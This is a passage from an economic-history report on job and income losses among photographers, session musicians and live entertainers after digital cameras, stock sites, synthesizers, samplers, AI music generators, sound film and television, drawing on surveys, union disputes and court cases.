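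Anderson (2013), in *At newspapers, photographers feel the brunt of job cuts*, used an annual newsroom census to compare job losses at US newspapers. The number of full-time photographers, artists and videographers fell by 43 percent, from 6,171 in 2000 to 3,493 in 2012, while the number of reporters and writers fell by 32 percent.

Newspapers were cutting staff for reasons unrelated to cameras, so reporters make a useful comparison group. If visual staff had declined only as fast as reporters, newspapers would have cut about 1,970 visual jobs instead of 2,678. Cheaper photography is the most likely explanation for the other 700 or so cuts, about a quarter of the total, but Donald Winslow of the National Press Photographers Association told Anderson that some papers had also targeted veterans because of their high salaries. The comparison probably overstates the camera's effect a little,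 since reporters who took their own pictures may have been less likely to lose their jobs.

The decline continued after 2012. Newspaper, book and directory publishers employed 6,610 photographers in 2002 and 1,580 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In 2023 the bureau also counted 2,020 photographers at streaming services, social networks and other online media. The online jobs paid better, averaging $38.23 an hour against $25.90 in publishing, but it isn't clear that former newspaper staff got them.

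The Chicago Sun-Times, which had moved printers into door-to-door sales in the 1990s, dismissed all 28 of its full-time photographers in May 2013. It planned to use freelancers and reporters instead (Miller, 2013, *Question of the day*). One of the 28, Andrew Nelles, told the journalism institute Poynter (2014) that he had quickly returned to freelancing, "but that's not the case for most people". Nelles had been on staff for only nine months and had freelanced before that, so he probably still had clients, while a colleague with twenty years on staff would have had to find them.

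The Washington Post had about 35 staff photographers in 1996 and eight by early 2026. On 4 February 2026 it laid off all eight, along with eight of its 14 photo editors, according to Fstoppers' *Washington Post Eliminates All Staff Photographers* (2026). It now relies on news agencies, freelancers and a photojournalism fellow. Digital cameras had been standard for twenty years by then, and the Post was cutting nearly half its newsroom, so the camera can't explain the timing. But digital distribution did make the staff easier to replace. The Associated Press alone sent out 1.34 million photographs in 2025, and subscribers pay a standing fee rather than a price per picture.

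Some employers dismiss staff photographers but let them continue as freelancers. *ACBJ laying off staff photographers* (Roush, 2026) reported that in November 2026 American City Business Journals told about a dozen staff photographers that their jobs would end on 1 January and that they could freelance. A photographer who accepts is worse off but still counts as a photographer in the employment statistics.

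About three-quarters of the photojournalists in an international survey covered by Poynter (2015) earned less than $40,000 a year. *The State of News Photography 2016* (2016) describes most of the participants in that survey as self-employed, well educated and struggling to earn enough from photography. The survey included only entrants to the World Press Photo contest, and without earlier figures for the same people we can't tell how much their incomes had changed.

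### Stock photographers

Before cheap online agencies, the price of a stock picture depended on how the customer would use it, such as in an advertisement, a brochure or a textbook. Pickerell (2020), in *Stock Photography's Historic Earnings Decline For Creators*, recalls publishing a 1989 guide to negotiating these prices. Photographers also needed an agency or a reputation to reach customers.

The website iStockphoto let amateurs sell pictures alongside professionals, at low prices based on image size. According to *Crowdsourcing Markets*, buyers had to purchase at least ten credits for $12, and each picture cost between one and 15 credits, or $1.20 to $18. The company's editors checked submissions, but the library still held 1.7 million images from 36,000 members, an average of about 47 each.

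Mark Harmel, a California freelancer who specialized in health-related pictures, faced this competition in 2004. In *The Rise of Crowdsourcing*, Howe (2006) describes how a museum in Washington considered buying his photographs at $100 to $150 each, until iStockphoto undercut him with pictures for about $1. An amateur with a salary from another job could be pleased with the extra money at that price, but a professional who had to cover travel, models and rent could accept it only if the picture sold more than a hundred times.

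Customers bought far more pictures at the lower price. Getty Images, a large traditional agency, bought iStockphoto for $50 million in 2006, and Howe reported that iStockphoto expected to sell about 10 million licences that year, several times as many as Getty's more expensive agencies. But far more sellers shared the money. Ten million licences among 36,000 members is about 280 each. Even if every customer had paid the top price of $18, the average member would have brought in about $5,000 a year before the company took its share.

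That makes one widely available income figure look too high. The *2008 Survey of Self-Employed Photographers, Illustrators or Graphic Designers*, by the trade newsletter Selling Stock, reported that sellers on the cheap sites earned an average of $25,287 in 2007, more than what 38 percent of traditional stock sellers earned. Some people sold through several sites, and the figures come from slightly different dates, but most respondents were very probably among the more successful sellers.

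Traditional prices fell as well. According to Selling Stock's *Decline In Average Licensing Fees*, the average fee in one collection that still charged by use dropped from $340 in 2005 to $190 in 2010, and the photographer received only part of it. More than half of the drop came after 2008, so the recession must have contributed along with the cheap agencies. Magazines were also buying less. Deccan Herald reported in 2010 that their advertising pages had fallen by 41 percent since 2000, which left less room for editorial photographs. The French Ministry of Culture (2007) argued that the rise of a few large agencies, including Getty and Corbis, had weakened photographers' bargaining power.

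The most direct evidence on incumbents is a small poll in which photographers who already sold through Getty compared their revenue with their own earlier earnings (Pickerell, 2007, *Trends For Getty Photographers*). Of the 69 who replied, 78 percent said their revenue was lower in early 2007 than in the same period a year before. All but two of the remaining 15 or so had enlarged their collections by at least 5 percent during 2006, so even a steady income usually took extra work. Unhappy photographers were probably more likely to reply, and the comparison covers only a few months.

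Some stock photographers turned to assignments. Respondents to Pickerell's *2008 Income Survey* (2009) earned an average of $110,409 from freelance work, excluding the top five, and 41 percent of that came from something other than stock. More than 80 percent also had income from outside self-employed photography or illustration, which Pickerell took as a sign that many had found ways to make up for falling prices. That may be right, but the figure could include amateurs with day jobs as well as professionals who had been forced to find one. The survey drew only 136 replies, down from 238 the year before.

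### Wedding, portrait and commercial freelancers

A wedding photographer who used film couldn't be sure the pictures had come out until the lab returned them. The digital camera removed most of that risk, which had been one of the better reasons to hire an expert. But customers still wanted someone to spend the day at the wedding, light the room, arrange the family and make an album. Companies still needed pictures of their own products, which no stock library could supply. These photographers sold their presence and judgement as well as the picture, so a cheap photograph from elsewhere was a poorer substitute for their work.

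But it became easier for newcomers to offer the same service. In its 2012 guide, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected falling camera prices to bring in more amateurs and hobbyists, and it warned that companies were increasingly using freelancers instead of hiring photographers. Payrolls did shrink. The industry group that includes photography studios employed 42,010 photographers in 2002 and 26,970 in 2023. The remaining studio jobs weren't especially well paid either. In 2024 the median employee in photographic services earned $18.08 an hour, according to the bureau, compared with $28.62 in publishing and broadcasting, where employers had cut so many posts.

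Data on freelancers' earnings are harder to find. Selling Stock's *2010 Photographer Income Survey Results* reports that a British survey of 1,698 photographers, which excluded amateurs, found an average freelance profit of £18,821 in 2009.

### Adaptation or replacement

The number of American photographers held up well and grew on most measures. The first three census figures below come from *Artists in the US Workforce* (2009), and the fourth comes from the National Endowment for the Arts' *Artists in the Workforce* (2022). The bureau's figures for 2004 and 2021 come from copies of its guide on Edinformatics and Truity.

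| Period | Photographers | Self-employed | Median hourly pay, employees only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, 1990 | 117,084 | – | – |
| Census Bureau, 2000 | 124,045 | – | – |
| Census Bureau, 2003–05 | 147,389 | – | – |
| Census Bureau, 2015–19 | 190,154 | 56.8% | – |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2004 | 129,000 | more than half | – |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2010 | 139,500 | 63% | $14.00 |
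| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2021 | 125,600 | 69% | – |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024 | 151,200 | 66% | $20.44 |

The two series measure different things. The census figures cover people whose main job is photography, while the bureau counts jobs.

Employed photographers' median wage was 86 percent of the national median in both 2010 and 2024, which gives some support to the optimistic view that photographers learned the new tools and kept working. But employees make up only about a third of the occupation. Based on the percentages in the table, there were between 51,000 and 52,000 salaried jobs in both years, while self-employed work grew from about 88,000 jobs to 100,000. All of the growth was therefore in self-employed work, which the wage figures don't cover.

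The census count of people whose main job was photography rose by about half between 2000 and the late 2010s. Weekend photographers can't account for that growth because the count excludes people with a different main job, although some of those counted may have had little work. The increase casts doubt on the pessimistic reading that part-time newcomers replaced people who had made a living from photography. Second jobs were common, however. The National Endowment for the Arts reported a secondary-job rate of 20.8 percent for photographers in 2005, compared with 6.5 percent for designers.

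Age gives a better idea of how many were newcomers. In 2015–19 the median photographer was 37, and someone aged 37 in 2017 had been 20 in 2000. About 95,000 of the 190,154 photographers were therefore too young to have been established when digital cameras arrived. At most 95,000 of the 124,045 photographers counted in 2000 could still have been working as photographers, so at least 29,000 had left. Newcomers didn't necessarily drive them out, because ordinary retirement would have removed more than 29,000 if photographers work for about forty years.

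Surveys of working photographers show that many veterans stayed in the business. In Selling Stock's 2010 survey, 117 of the 251 people who reported their experience had been in the business for at least 16 years. *Copyright Contracts and Earnings of Visual Creators* (2011), a survey of 5,800 British designers, artists, illustrators and photographers, found less change over the previous decade in most fields than the usual accounts of decline suggest. But surveys like these miss people who have already quit.

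The pessimistic reading better fits newspapers, where staff lost jobs, and stock photography, where established sellers reported falling revenue. The optimistic reading remains plausible for wedding and portrait photographers, but the growing number of photographers is weak evidence for it because about half of them were newcomers.

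## Session musicians after drum machines, samplers and AI music

Since the 1980s, digital samplers have let record producers reuse old performances. Session musicians, freelancers paid to play on other people's records, film scores, advertisements and shows, had the most to lose.

Session musicians' losses are hard to count. In Scottish Left Review's *Music lessons for the movement?*, the historians Martin Cloonan and John Williamson estimate that only 5 to 10 percent of the UK Musicians' Union's 30,000 or so members have full-time salaried posts. If a freelance drummer gets half as many calls as he used to, the loss doesn't appear as a dismissal or a smaller payroll.

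### What each machine replaced

The drum machine took over a session drummer's part. The user enters a pattern step by step, often sixteen steps to the bar, and the machine repeats it in exact time. Early models imitated drums with electronic tones. The Linn LM-1 of 1980 played short digital recordings of real drums, and a producer could change the beat without calling a drummer back to the studio.

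Synthesizers let one keyboard player imitate a whole string or horn section by generating a tone electronically and shaping its pitch, brightness and loudness. The imitations of the early 1980s were rough. Sampled orchestras are much better because they use recordings of real musicians playing every note on each instrument at several volumes and in several styles. When a composer presses a key, software plays the matching recording.

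Musicians who record for a sampled orchestra help make a product that competes with them, so their terms matter a good deal. Members of the BBC Symphony Orchestra who recorded one such product receive a share of the profit from every copy sold, according to Far Out's *Why did the Musicians Union outlaw synthesisers in 1982?* A violinist who took a flat fee for similar work would have been paid for a few days and then competed with the recording for years.

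A sampler can also copy a fragment of an existing record. A producer might loop two bars of drumming from a 1970 single and build a new song on top. The loop replaces a new performance, and the drummer who loses that work may be the one who played on the old record.

The number of new jobs for each displaced musician depended on the machine. If a producer replaced a drummer with a drum machine programmer, the drummer could in principle become the programmer. But if an arranger replaced twelve string players with two and a synthesizer, there was one new job for ten displaced people, and it required keyboard skills that many violinists didn't have. Producers could also do the programming themselves, as designers had begun to set their own type.

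### The London motion of 1982

When Barry Manilow toured Britain in January 1982, he used synthesizer players instead of the orchestra from his previous tour. On 23 May the Central London Branch of the Musicians' Union passed a motion to ban synthesizers, drum machines and any other electronic device that could recreate the sound of conventional instruments. Its members were especially worried about the orchestra pits of West End theatres, according to MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths*.

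Many later accounts, including Far Out's, treat this as a ban by the whole union. Duxson (2022), in *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today*, writes that it never became official policy and that the union's executive passed a far more nuanced resolution in November. MusicRadar also calls the executive's resolution a ban, and both articles mention that a ban was lifted in the late 1990s, but MusicRadar found no case of anyone enforcing it.

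Evidence from the time suggests that the union had no general ban on synthesizers. In *Overtones*, a December 1985 interview in One Two Testing, the union's general secretary, John Morton, said that complaints from displaced players didn't amount to "a policy on synthesisers". The union's members included synthesizer players and drum-machine operators. Morton had never heard anyone object to a musician building a string quartet electronically for his own record, but the union did object when an arranger hired two string players and a synthesizer to avoid paying a full section. Cloonan and Williamson likewise conclude that people often wrongly accused the union of trying to ban new technology, and that it had become more cautious after failing to stop sound film.

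From 1965 to 1978, the union imposed an embargo on British sessions for library music, the ready-made tracks that film and television producers license. *Under suspicion* (Roy, 2023) reconstructs the embargo from archives. Publishers could still record in continental Europe, so the ban protected British players only as long as foreign recordings were inconvenient or inferior.

### Minimum orchestras on Broadway

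New York's musicians bargained over the number of players instead of the type of instrument. The contract between Broadway producers and Local 802 of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) sets a minimum orchestra size for each theatre. A producer who replaced the violins with a synthesizer still had to pay the minimum number of musicians, so the machine saved little money. Some producers met the minimum by paying "walkers", musicians who did not play.

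In February 2003 the producers proposed abolishing the minimums, and the musicians struck on 7 March. The producers planned to keep their musicals open with virtual orchestras, computers that play sampled instruments while an operator adjusts the tempo to follow the conductor. They had spent up to $100,000 a show on the equipment, according to *Broadway Musicians Take a Stand* (Elsila, 2003), an account from the union's own magazine. But the musicians had support that the Daily News printers had lacked in 1974. Actors and stagehands refused to cross the picket line, and the musicals closed for four days.

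The settlement set minimums of 19 players at six of the largest theatres and 18 at seven others for ten years, which guaranteed 240 places. The producers' last offer, a minimum of 13 at each theatre, would have guaranteed 169 there. Even so, the union gave up 93 minimum places across Broadway. The loss of work was probably smaller, since many of the smaller theatres already used more musicians than they had to.

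Shows already running kept their old minimums, which protected their musicians for the time being. But pit musicians work show by show, so a violinist whose musical closed in 2004 had to look for her next job under the lower minimums. This protection was much weaker than the New York printers' lifetime guarantees.

Local 802 also pursued smaller employers. The Opera Company of Brooklyn had planned to perform *The Magic Flute* with a virtual orchestra and no live players, but agreed not to use one in any future production. Federal labour officials found nothing illegal in the agreement, as Playbill reports in *National Labor Relations Board Dismisses Charge Against Musicians Union*. Another New York ensemble, Musica Viva, accepted a ban in its 2004–07 contract.

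The 19-player minimum still applied after the ten-year promise ended. In 2023 the producers of *Here Lies Love*, a musical about Imelda Marcos set in a disco, planned to use only recorded music. Playbill's *Broadway's Here Lies Love Changes Course, Is Now Hiring Live Union Musicians* reports that after the union objected, they agreed to hire 12 musicians and keep the recorded tracks. Three of the 12 were actor-musicians already due to appear, so the dispute created about nine playing jobs, fewer than the 19 the contract required.

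*Synthesizers, Virtual Orchestras, and Ableton Live* (2019) argues that the union's resistance can stifle musical innovation. A hip hop or electronic dance music show may need programmed sounds as part of its style, and a rule written for violins and trumpets makes such a show more expensive. The objection is fair, but producers can apply for permission to use fewer players. The rule has still preserved more live playing than producers wanted to pay for, at some cost to them and perhaps to their audiences.

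### Los Angeles session wages

Evidence on pay is weaker for records than for Broadway. A Local 802 survey found 40 percent fewer players on recording contracts in 1984 than in 1983, when sampled drums and cheap digital synthesizers were spreading through studios. But this figure comes from *The only thing constant is change* (Pawlo, 2024), an opinion piece by a woodwind player who had worked for the union and was recalling the survey four decades later. The contracts also cover only union sessions, so work that moved to non-union studios would look the same as work lost to machines.

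The most widely cited figures are from Los Angeles. Session wages there fell from $50 million to $15.5 million in 15 years, according to a December 2014 report by the Los Angeles Alliance for a New Economy, an advocacy group. Hypebot's *LA Studio Musicians Income Fell 68%* dates the lower figure to 2013. The report was part of a campaign against recording film scores abroad. The report's summary, EARN's *Keeping the Score*, blames studios for sending work overseas to save relatively small sums.

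The Los Angeles Times' *Who gets left out of all those Hollywood tax incentives?* (2014) lists a broader range of causes, and a later column in the same newspaper adds streaming contracts. These causes affected players in different ways.

| Cause | What happened to the session | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesizers and sampled orchestras | It became smaller or disappeared | Composers and producers |
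| Existing pop songs in place of a score | It never took place | Owners of the songs and recordings |
| Recording abroad | Musicians in another country played it | Those musicians, and the studio |
| Package deals | The composer paid for it out of a single fee | Producers, and composers who kept costs down |
| Streaming contracts | It often paid less and brought no later royalties | Streaming services |

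The timing of the fall in wages doesn't show how much each cause contributed. ArtsJournal's *Offshoring Hollywood Musicians* (2014) puts film and television wages for members of Local 47, the Los Angeles union, at $30 million in 2007 and about $15 million a year by 2014. If these figures are comparable with the report's, wages fell by 5 or 6 percent a year before 2007 and about 10 percent a year afterward. But in those same few years, sampled orchestras improved, foreign studios competed for more work and a recession began.

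Sending blockbuster scores abroad can't account for most of the $34.5 million fall in wages. The Los Angeles Times calculated that music's normal share of the $130 million budget for *The Hunger Games: Catching Fire* would be less than $600,000. At that rate, the lost wages equal the music spending on at least 57 films of the same size every year, far more than Hollywood makes. Sending scores abroad may account for more of the decline once television and smaller films are included.

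Package deals make it harder still to separate foreign recording from technology. Under these deals, a composer receives a single fee to write and record the whole score, and pays any players out of it. This gives composers a reason to use software, cheaper musicians abroad, or both. The report estimated that package deals covered more than 65 percent of film scoring and 95 percent of television work. Technology also helped the work move abroad. John Debney, for example, stayed in Los Angeles while an orchestra in Macedonia recorded the score of *Draft Day*.

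The Nation's *Entertainment Companies Get $1.5 Billion in Tax Breaks Each Year* cites an AFM estimate that musicians lost $10 million in lifetime pay when four Lionsgate films recorded their scores abroad. That average of $2.5 million a film seems high. Even for a film on the scale of *Catching Fire*, $600,000 in session pay and $1.2 million in later royalties would total only $1.8 million.

Session wages also understate a veteran's income because they leave out those later royalties, called residuals, which musicians receive when a film moves to television, disc or another format. A Los Angeles tuba player quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *How the rise of streaming* said many older colleagues got two-thirds or more of their annual income this way. A fall in sessions hurts these veterans gradually but affects newcomers at once, because newcomers have no old films to draw on. Productions made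 for streaming paid no residuals when that article appeared in 2019, but the AFM won some in its 2024 contract.

Session work would probably have declined somewhat even without these changes to film scoring. Hypebot reported that the number of full-time songwriters in Nashville had fallen by 80 percent since 2000, according to their trade association. The songwriters had lost income because album sales collapsed, not because drum machines replaced them. The collapse also left record companies with less money for sessions.

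### Did players become programmers and producers?

Morton expected drummers to move toward programming drum machines, except in settings such as jazz clubs where audiences would still want a live player. Some did, including Jimmy Bralower, a New York drummer who became a drum programmer in the 1980s and worked on Steve Winwood's *Back in the High Life*. Trevor Horn went from playing bass on sessions to producing records full of synthesizers and samples. Both men gained influence over the records they worked on.

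It is hard to tell how typical the musicians who adapted were. Producers and programmers appear in album credits and give interviews, but interviewers rarely seek out drummers who left music for other work. Pawlo, who was Local 802's recording representative for years, writes that technology eliminated thousands of jobs while "a few folks" worked out how to adapt. That is one person's impression, though he was well placed to form it.

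Union membership doesn't reliably show how many musicians were working either. The Musicians' Union had stayed at around 38,000 members for several years before 1985, but it admitted anyone who earned money from music and didn't check whether members were still working.

Newcomers gained in film music. Far Out describes how established composers in the 1990s hired assistants who knew the new digital instruments, and how some of those assistants then became leading composers. Hans Zimmer is its main example. These newcomers moved up because of the technology, but most hadn't been orchestral players.

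MusicRadar argues that technology also enlarged the music business by letting many more people make records. This is plausible, and it benefits people who could never have afforded a studio. But someone who makes a record alone on a computer doesn't hire a session band. More music therefore needn't mean more work for session musicians, unlike the extra cloth from power looms, which did mean more work in weaving.

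Album credits could provide a better test. A researcher could list the drummers credited on records from 1978 to 1980 and check whether they were credited ten years later as players, programmers or producers. A missing name wouldn't prove that a drummer had left music, since many musicians teach or play live, but the result would cover hundreds of ordinary players.

### Who got paid for a sample

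A recording usually involves two copyrights. One covers the song, meaning the melody and words, and normally belongs to its writer or a music publisher. The other covers the particular recording and normally belongs to a record company. Session players typically own neither, because they give up any rights in their performance in return for a fee.

Producers in the 1980s often used samples without permission. In *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records* (1991), a federal court in New York ruled on a rap song by Biz Markie that sampled Gilbert O'Sullivan's "Alone Again (Naturally)". The judge began his opinion with "Thou shalt not steal", stopped further sales of the song, and referred the matter to prosecutors. Record companies responded by seeking licences much more systematically.

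*Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005) dealt with a much smaller sample, about two seconds of guitar that the rap group N.W.A. had taken from a Funkadelic record, lowered in pitch and looped. A lower court thought the copying too slight to matter, but the appeals court held that any direct copying from a recording required permission. Another federal appeals court rejected that rule in 2016 in a case about Madonna's "Vogue", so American law remains divided.

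The *Bridgeport* rule could also create work for session musicians. Copyright in a recording covers only the actual recorded sounds, so a producer who hires a band to imitate them needs permission only from the owner of the song. The court noted that this option would limit how much a record company could charge for a sample. Hip-hop producers did hire players to recreate old funk parts, and some British studios came to specialize in remaking samples. The legal reason to hire players is strong, but it isn't clear how much work this produced.

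The rulings on sampling decided which owners got paid, but seldom helped the musicians who were sampled most. Clyde Stubblefield played the drum break on James Brown's "Funky Drummer", which producers sampled on well over a thousand records. Brown had the songwriting credit, and Stubblefield had no right to license the recording. Gregory Coleman's drumming on the Winstons' "Amen, Brother" became the basis of whole styles of dance music, and he received no royalties.

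Even composing the piece didn't always help a musician whose playing was sampled. James Newton wrote and played the flute piece "Choir", and the Beastie Boys licensed a six-second sample of the recording from his label, ECM, but not the composition. Newton sued and lost in 2003 because the court considered the three notes they had used too small a part of the composition to infringe his copyright.

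*Creative License* (2011), Kembrew McLeod and Peter DiCola's book on sample licensing, draws on interviews with more than a hundred musicians, lawyers and others. McLeod and DiCola estimated that two sample-heavy albums, Public Enemy's *Fear of a Black Planet* and the Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique*, would have lost money on every copy if the groups had licensed all the samples at later prices. Stricter enforcement gave owners more bargaining power, but because several owners could each demand a large share of the same song, it could also prevent a record that would have paid them something.

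Copyright owners may gain from sampling even without a fee. W. Michael Schuster's *Fair Use, Girl Talk, and Digital Sampling* (2014) found that songs sampled on a 2010 album by the DJ Girl Talk generally sold better in the year after its release than in the year before. The result fell slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the DJ may have chosen songs that were already becoming popular again. If the effect is real, the extra revenue goes to the owners of the song and the recording, and a session drummer who accepted a flat fee in 1970 gets none of it.

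### AI music in 2025 and 2026

Suno, Udio and similar generators produce a finished song, including vocals, from a written request. They can replace the composer, singer, players and producer at once. Unlike a sample, the generated song also has no obvious source recording to license.

In January 2025 the streaming service Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 10 percent of its uploads. By April 2026 it was receiving 75,000 a day, or 44 percent, according to figures cited in Live in the Future (2026). By these figures, other uploads rose slightly, from about 90,000 to 95,000 a day, so AI tracks had not yet reduced the amount of human music uploaded to Deezer.

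*Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026) reports an analysis of more than a million songs released in July 2026 by SubmitHub, which sells a detection tool. SubmitHub classified 23.2 percent of the songs as entirely AI-generated and another 15.3 percent as containing AI material that people had modified. The headline figure combines both groups, so it overstates how much music is fully automated. Some of the modified songs may have involved paid musicians.

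Few people listen to most AI tracks. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that AI songs accounted for less than 3 percent of Deezer's streams, and that most of those streams were fraudulent, probably from bots. Many streaming services divide a pool of royalties by each artist's share of streams, so even fake streams can reduce what other musicians earn. If AI tracks had a full 3 percent of streams and Deezer paid for all of them, an artist who would otherwise receive $1,000 would get $970. Deezer says it doesn't pay for fraudulent streams. If 85 percent of AI streams are fraudulent, as Live in the Future reports, and Deezer catches them all, the artist would lose about $5.

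This calculation covers recording artists' royalties on one service. Session players who work for flat fees lose little when those royalties fall, but they lose work when an advertiser, video maker or songwriter generates a track instead of hiring them. Streaming figures don't measure that lost work.

In Berklee's *BEATL x Adobe Present In Sync* (2026), a survey of 1,003 people working with music and video, 32.7 percent said they had used AI-generated music as the final soundtrack of published content. Some would otherwise have hired a musician or licensed a library track, but others would have used free music or none, so the figure doesn't measure lost jobs.

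Musicians also use AI themselves. ArtistDirect's *AI Music Adoption Among Musicians* (2026) compares several surveys, whose results vary with who was asked. The Australasian rights society APRA AMCOS found that 38 percent of 4,274 respondents had used AI in their work in 2024. The music app Moises found 67 percent in a sample recruited largely through its app. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that professionals mostly use AI to restore, mix and master recordings, and rarely to generate whole tracks. If so, mixing and mastering engineers may lose work to their clients before session players do.

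Listeners may give human musicians some protection, but only if they know who made the music. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people said, on average, that they were more likely to replay AI songs than human ones. Once told that AI had made a song, listeners, especially pop fans, became less willing to replay it or pay for it. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* reports a separate study in which listeners engaged less deeply with music labelled as AI even when a person had composed it. But SubmitHub found that submitters had labelled 31 percent of AI-generated songs as not AI-generated. Viewers of advertisements seldom see a label.

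The large income losses cited in public debate are forecasts. CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for creators, projected that people in music would lose almost a quarter of their income over four years, according to heise online's *AI study*. The French and German royalty societies SACEM and GEMA estimated a 27 percent fall by 2028. These organizations mainly represent songwriters, composers and publishers, and they campaign for payment from AI companies. Even accurate royalty forecasts would be weak evidence about session fees.

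Complete Music Update reported in *UK government needs to urgently address creator concerns over AI* (2026) that just under 80 percent of British music creators told the royalty society PRS for Music they were concerned about competition from AI. Their concern is reasonable given what the generators can do, but surveys of musicians' fears aren't evidence of losses. Researchers could use union contracts to check whether session players have already lost work to AI, but they would also need to count the sessions that moved abroad or to non-union studios.

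## Live entertainers after sound film and television

Cinema musicians and variety performers lost their work to other performers when sound film and television let one performance replace thousands of live ones, much as one piece of software can replace many separate commissions. This wasn't automation in the narrow sense, because people still played the music and told the jokes. Television also provides unusually good evidence on how a wider market divides income between the best performers and everyone else.

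### Cinema musicians after 1927

Silent films needed live music, from a single organist in a neighbourhood cinema to a full orchestra downtown. *Stage to Studio* (Kraft, 1996) tells the history of the musicians who lost this work. According to H-Soz-Kult's review of the book, *A New Sound of Music*, cinemas employed about a quarter of America's professional instrumentalists by 1928 and paid them much more than other skilled workers earned.

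Once films carried their own music, cinema owners could save money by dismissing their musicians. Sound equipment cost $9,000 to $15,000, while a 15-piece orchestra could cost close to $50,000 a year, according to *Music History* (2010) in Allegro, the magazine of New York's musicians' union. At those prices, the equipment paid for itself in less than four months.

Weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, but this didn't help the musicians, because a recorded soundtrack could be played to any number of viewers without any more work from them.

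The number of theatre musicians who paid a union levy on their earnings fell from 19,780 in 1928–29 to 9,795 in 1930–31, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931). Because the Depression began in those years, the bureau also studied Washington, which it believed had suffered less than any other city of its size. White cinemas there cut their regular musicians from 170 to 70 under an October 1930 agreement with the union, and Black cinemas kept two of 23.

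In its Washington study, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) also found out what 101 of the displaced white musicians were doing about a year later.

| Situation in 1931 | Musicians |
|---|---|
| Full-time work in music | 11 |
| Part-time playing or teaching | 19 |
| Work in another field | 21 |
| No job, supported by family | 13 |
| No job and no support | 9 |
| Left Washington | 20 |
| Unknown | 8 |

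Even if everyone who left the city or lost touch had found full-time work in music, the total would be only 39 of the 101. Some of the 11 who found such work in Washington may have displaced other musicians, because hotel and restaurant orchestras were dismissing players and hiring former cinema musicians. The survey covers one city over a short period and doesn't report the musicians' new pay, but it follows individuals, which is rare in this subject.

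Radio and film studios offered musicians some new work, but far too little to replace the theatre jobs they had lost. At one Washington radio station, 81 musicians earned an average of $63 over four weeks in April 1931, less than a cinema musician typically earned in one week. The union's president estimated that Hollywood's studios employed about 250 musicians in 1930, according to *Labor Troubles*, a history of the film industry's change to sound. That is one studio job for every 40 theatre jobs lost.

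Among existing workers, those in the projection booth moved up. Washington's white cinemas promoted 34 projectionists' assistants to full operators, raising their pay from about $15 a week to at least $40. But sound projection soon became more routine, and when contracts began to expire in 1930, New York's projectionists accepted a 25 percent pay cut over two years.

Musicians' strikes won only short delays. In St. Louis, some players received full pay for seven weeks without playing. In the 1940s the union struck against the record companies and made them pay into a fund for musicians displaced by technology, which Kraft considers the first of its kind. Brooks (1997) found many errors in Kraft's history of the record industry but thought the book much stronger on these strikes. The fund came more than a decade after most of the cinema layoffs, too late for many of the musicians who lost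 those jobs.

### How a wider market can hurt most performers

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen argued that technology that widens a market can make the best performers very rich while taking customers from the rest. Koenig (2023), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, used the arrival of television in the United States to test this superstar model.

The model requires that performers can reach more people cheaply and that customers don't see several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent one. Koenig said in the American Economic Association's *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023) that listening to two mediocre comedians is much less rewarding than seeing one good show.

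In Koenig's version, a performer with talent t on a stage of size s brings in revenue of π(st)^(1/φ), where π is the price of entertainment and φ is higher when it is harder to serve a large audience. The best performers get the largest stages because their talent earns the most there. Each performer's pay is a fixed share of the revenue they bring in.

Suppose st is 4 for a star and 1 for an ordinary performer, the price is 1, and φ is 2. The star brings in 2 and the ordinary performer 1. If television lowers φ to 1, the star brings in 4 at the old price, while the ordinary performer still brings in 1. But the star now supplies much more entertainment, so the price falls, say to 0.75. The star then brings in 3, which is 50 percent more than before television, and the ordinary performer brings in 0.75, which is 25 percent less. Some ordinary performers would now earn more in another occupation,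 so they leave.

With a stronger demand response, the price would fall less and ordinary performers might lose little.

A comedian can keep every task in the job and still lose work because a better comedian now reaches the whole city through film or television. Autor and Thompson's model, in which pay holds up when workers keep the expert tasks, doesn't cover this kind of loss.

### The test with local television stations

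Early television stations filmed most shows live and near their antennas, because recordings looked poor and the technology for relaying shows between stations was primitive. A new station therefore gave local performers a much larger audience. Koenig used the 1940 to 1970 censuses to compare actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers across 722 local labour markets where stations opened at different times.

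This difference-in-differences comparison would mislead if stations had opened where entertainers were about to prosper anyway. The Federal Communications Commission, which licensed the stations, ranked places by fixed characteristics such as population, so a local boom in entertainment shouldn't have affected the order. An unplanned pause in licensing provided a better check. In 1948 the commission discovered an error in its model of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years. Cities next in line for a station had to wait, and the 1950 census recorded their entertainers' pay during the delay. If something other than television had been raising top pay in cities of this kind, these cities should have seen a rise too, but they didn't.

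Koenig also checked what happened when local filming ended. After the videotape recorder appeared in 1956, stations could broadcast good recordings from elsewhere, and filming moved to Los Angeles and New York. By the 1970 census, the difference between places with and without early stations had disappeared. Top pay for doctors, engineers and managers also didn't change in the cities that got stations. Together, these results make it very likely that television caused the changes in entertainers' pay.

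### Audiences, pay and jobs

In a February 2021 draft, Koenig measures potential audiences by theatre capacity and by the number of homes with a television within range of a station. By this measure, live shows could reach an average of 1,165 people, while the median television station could reach about 75,000 households. The draft's abstract says that top entertainers' audiences grew nearly threefold, a far smaller increase than those figures suggest. A December 2021 draft, which has the same abstract as the published article, says only that audiences became an order of magnitude larger. The increase was clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain.

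One new television station raised the share of local entertainers whose wages put them in the top 1 percent of all American earners from about 4 percent to about 8 percent. Koenig calculated the share using a fixed number of entertainers, so it couldn't rise just because low-paid performers left. The two drafts of Koenig's paper agree on this result but differ on some of the results for lower pay levels.

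| Position among all US earners | Change in entertainers, February 2021 draft | Change in entertainers, December 2021 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | Doubled | Doubled |
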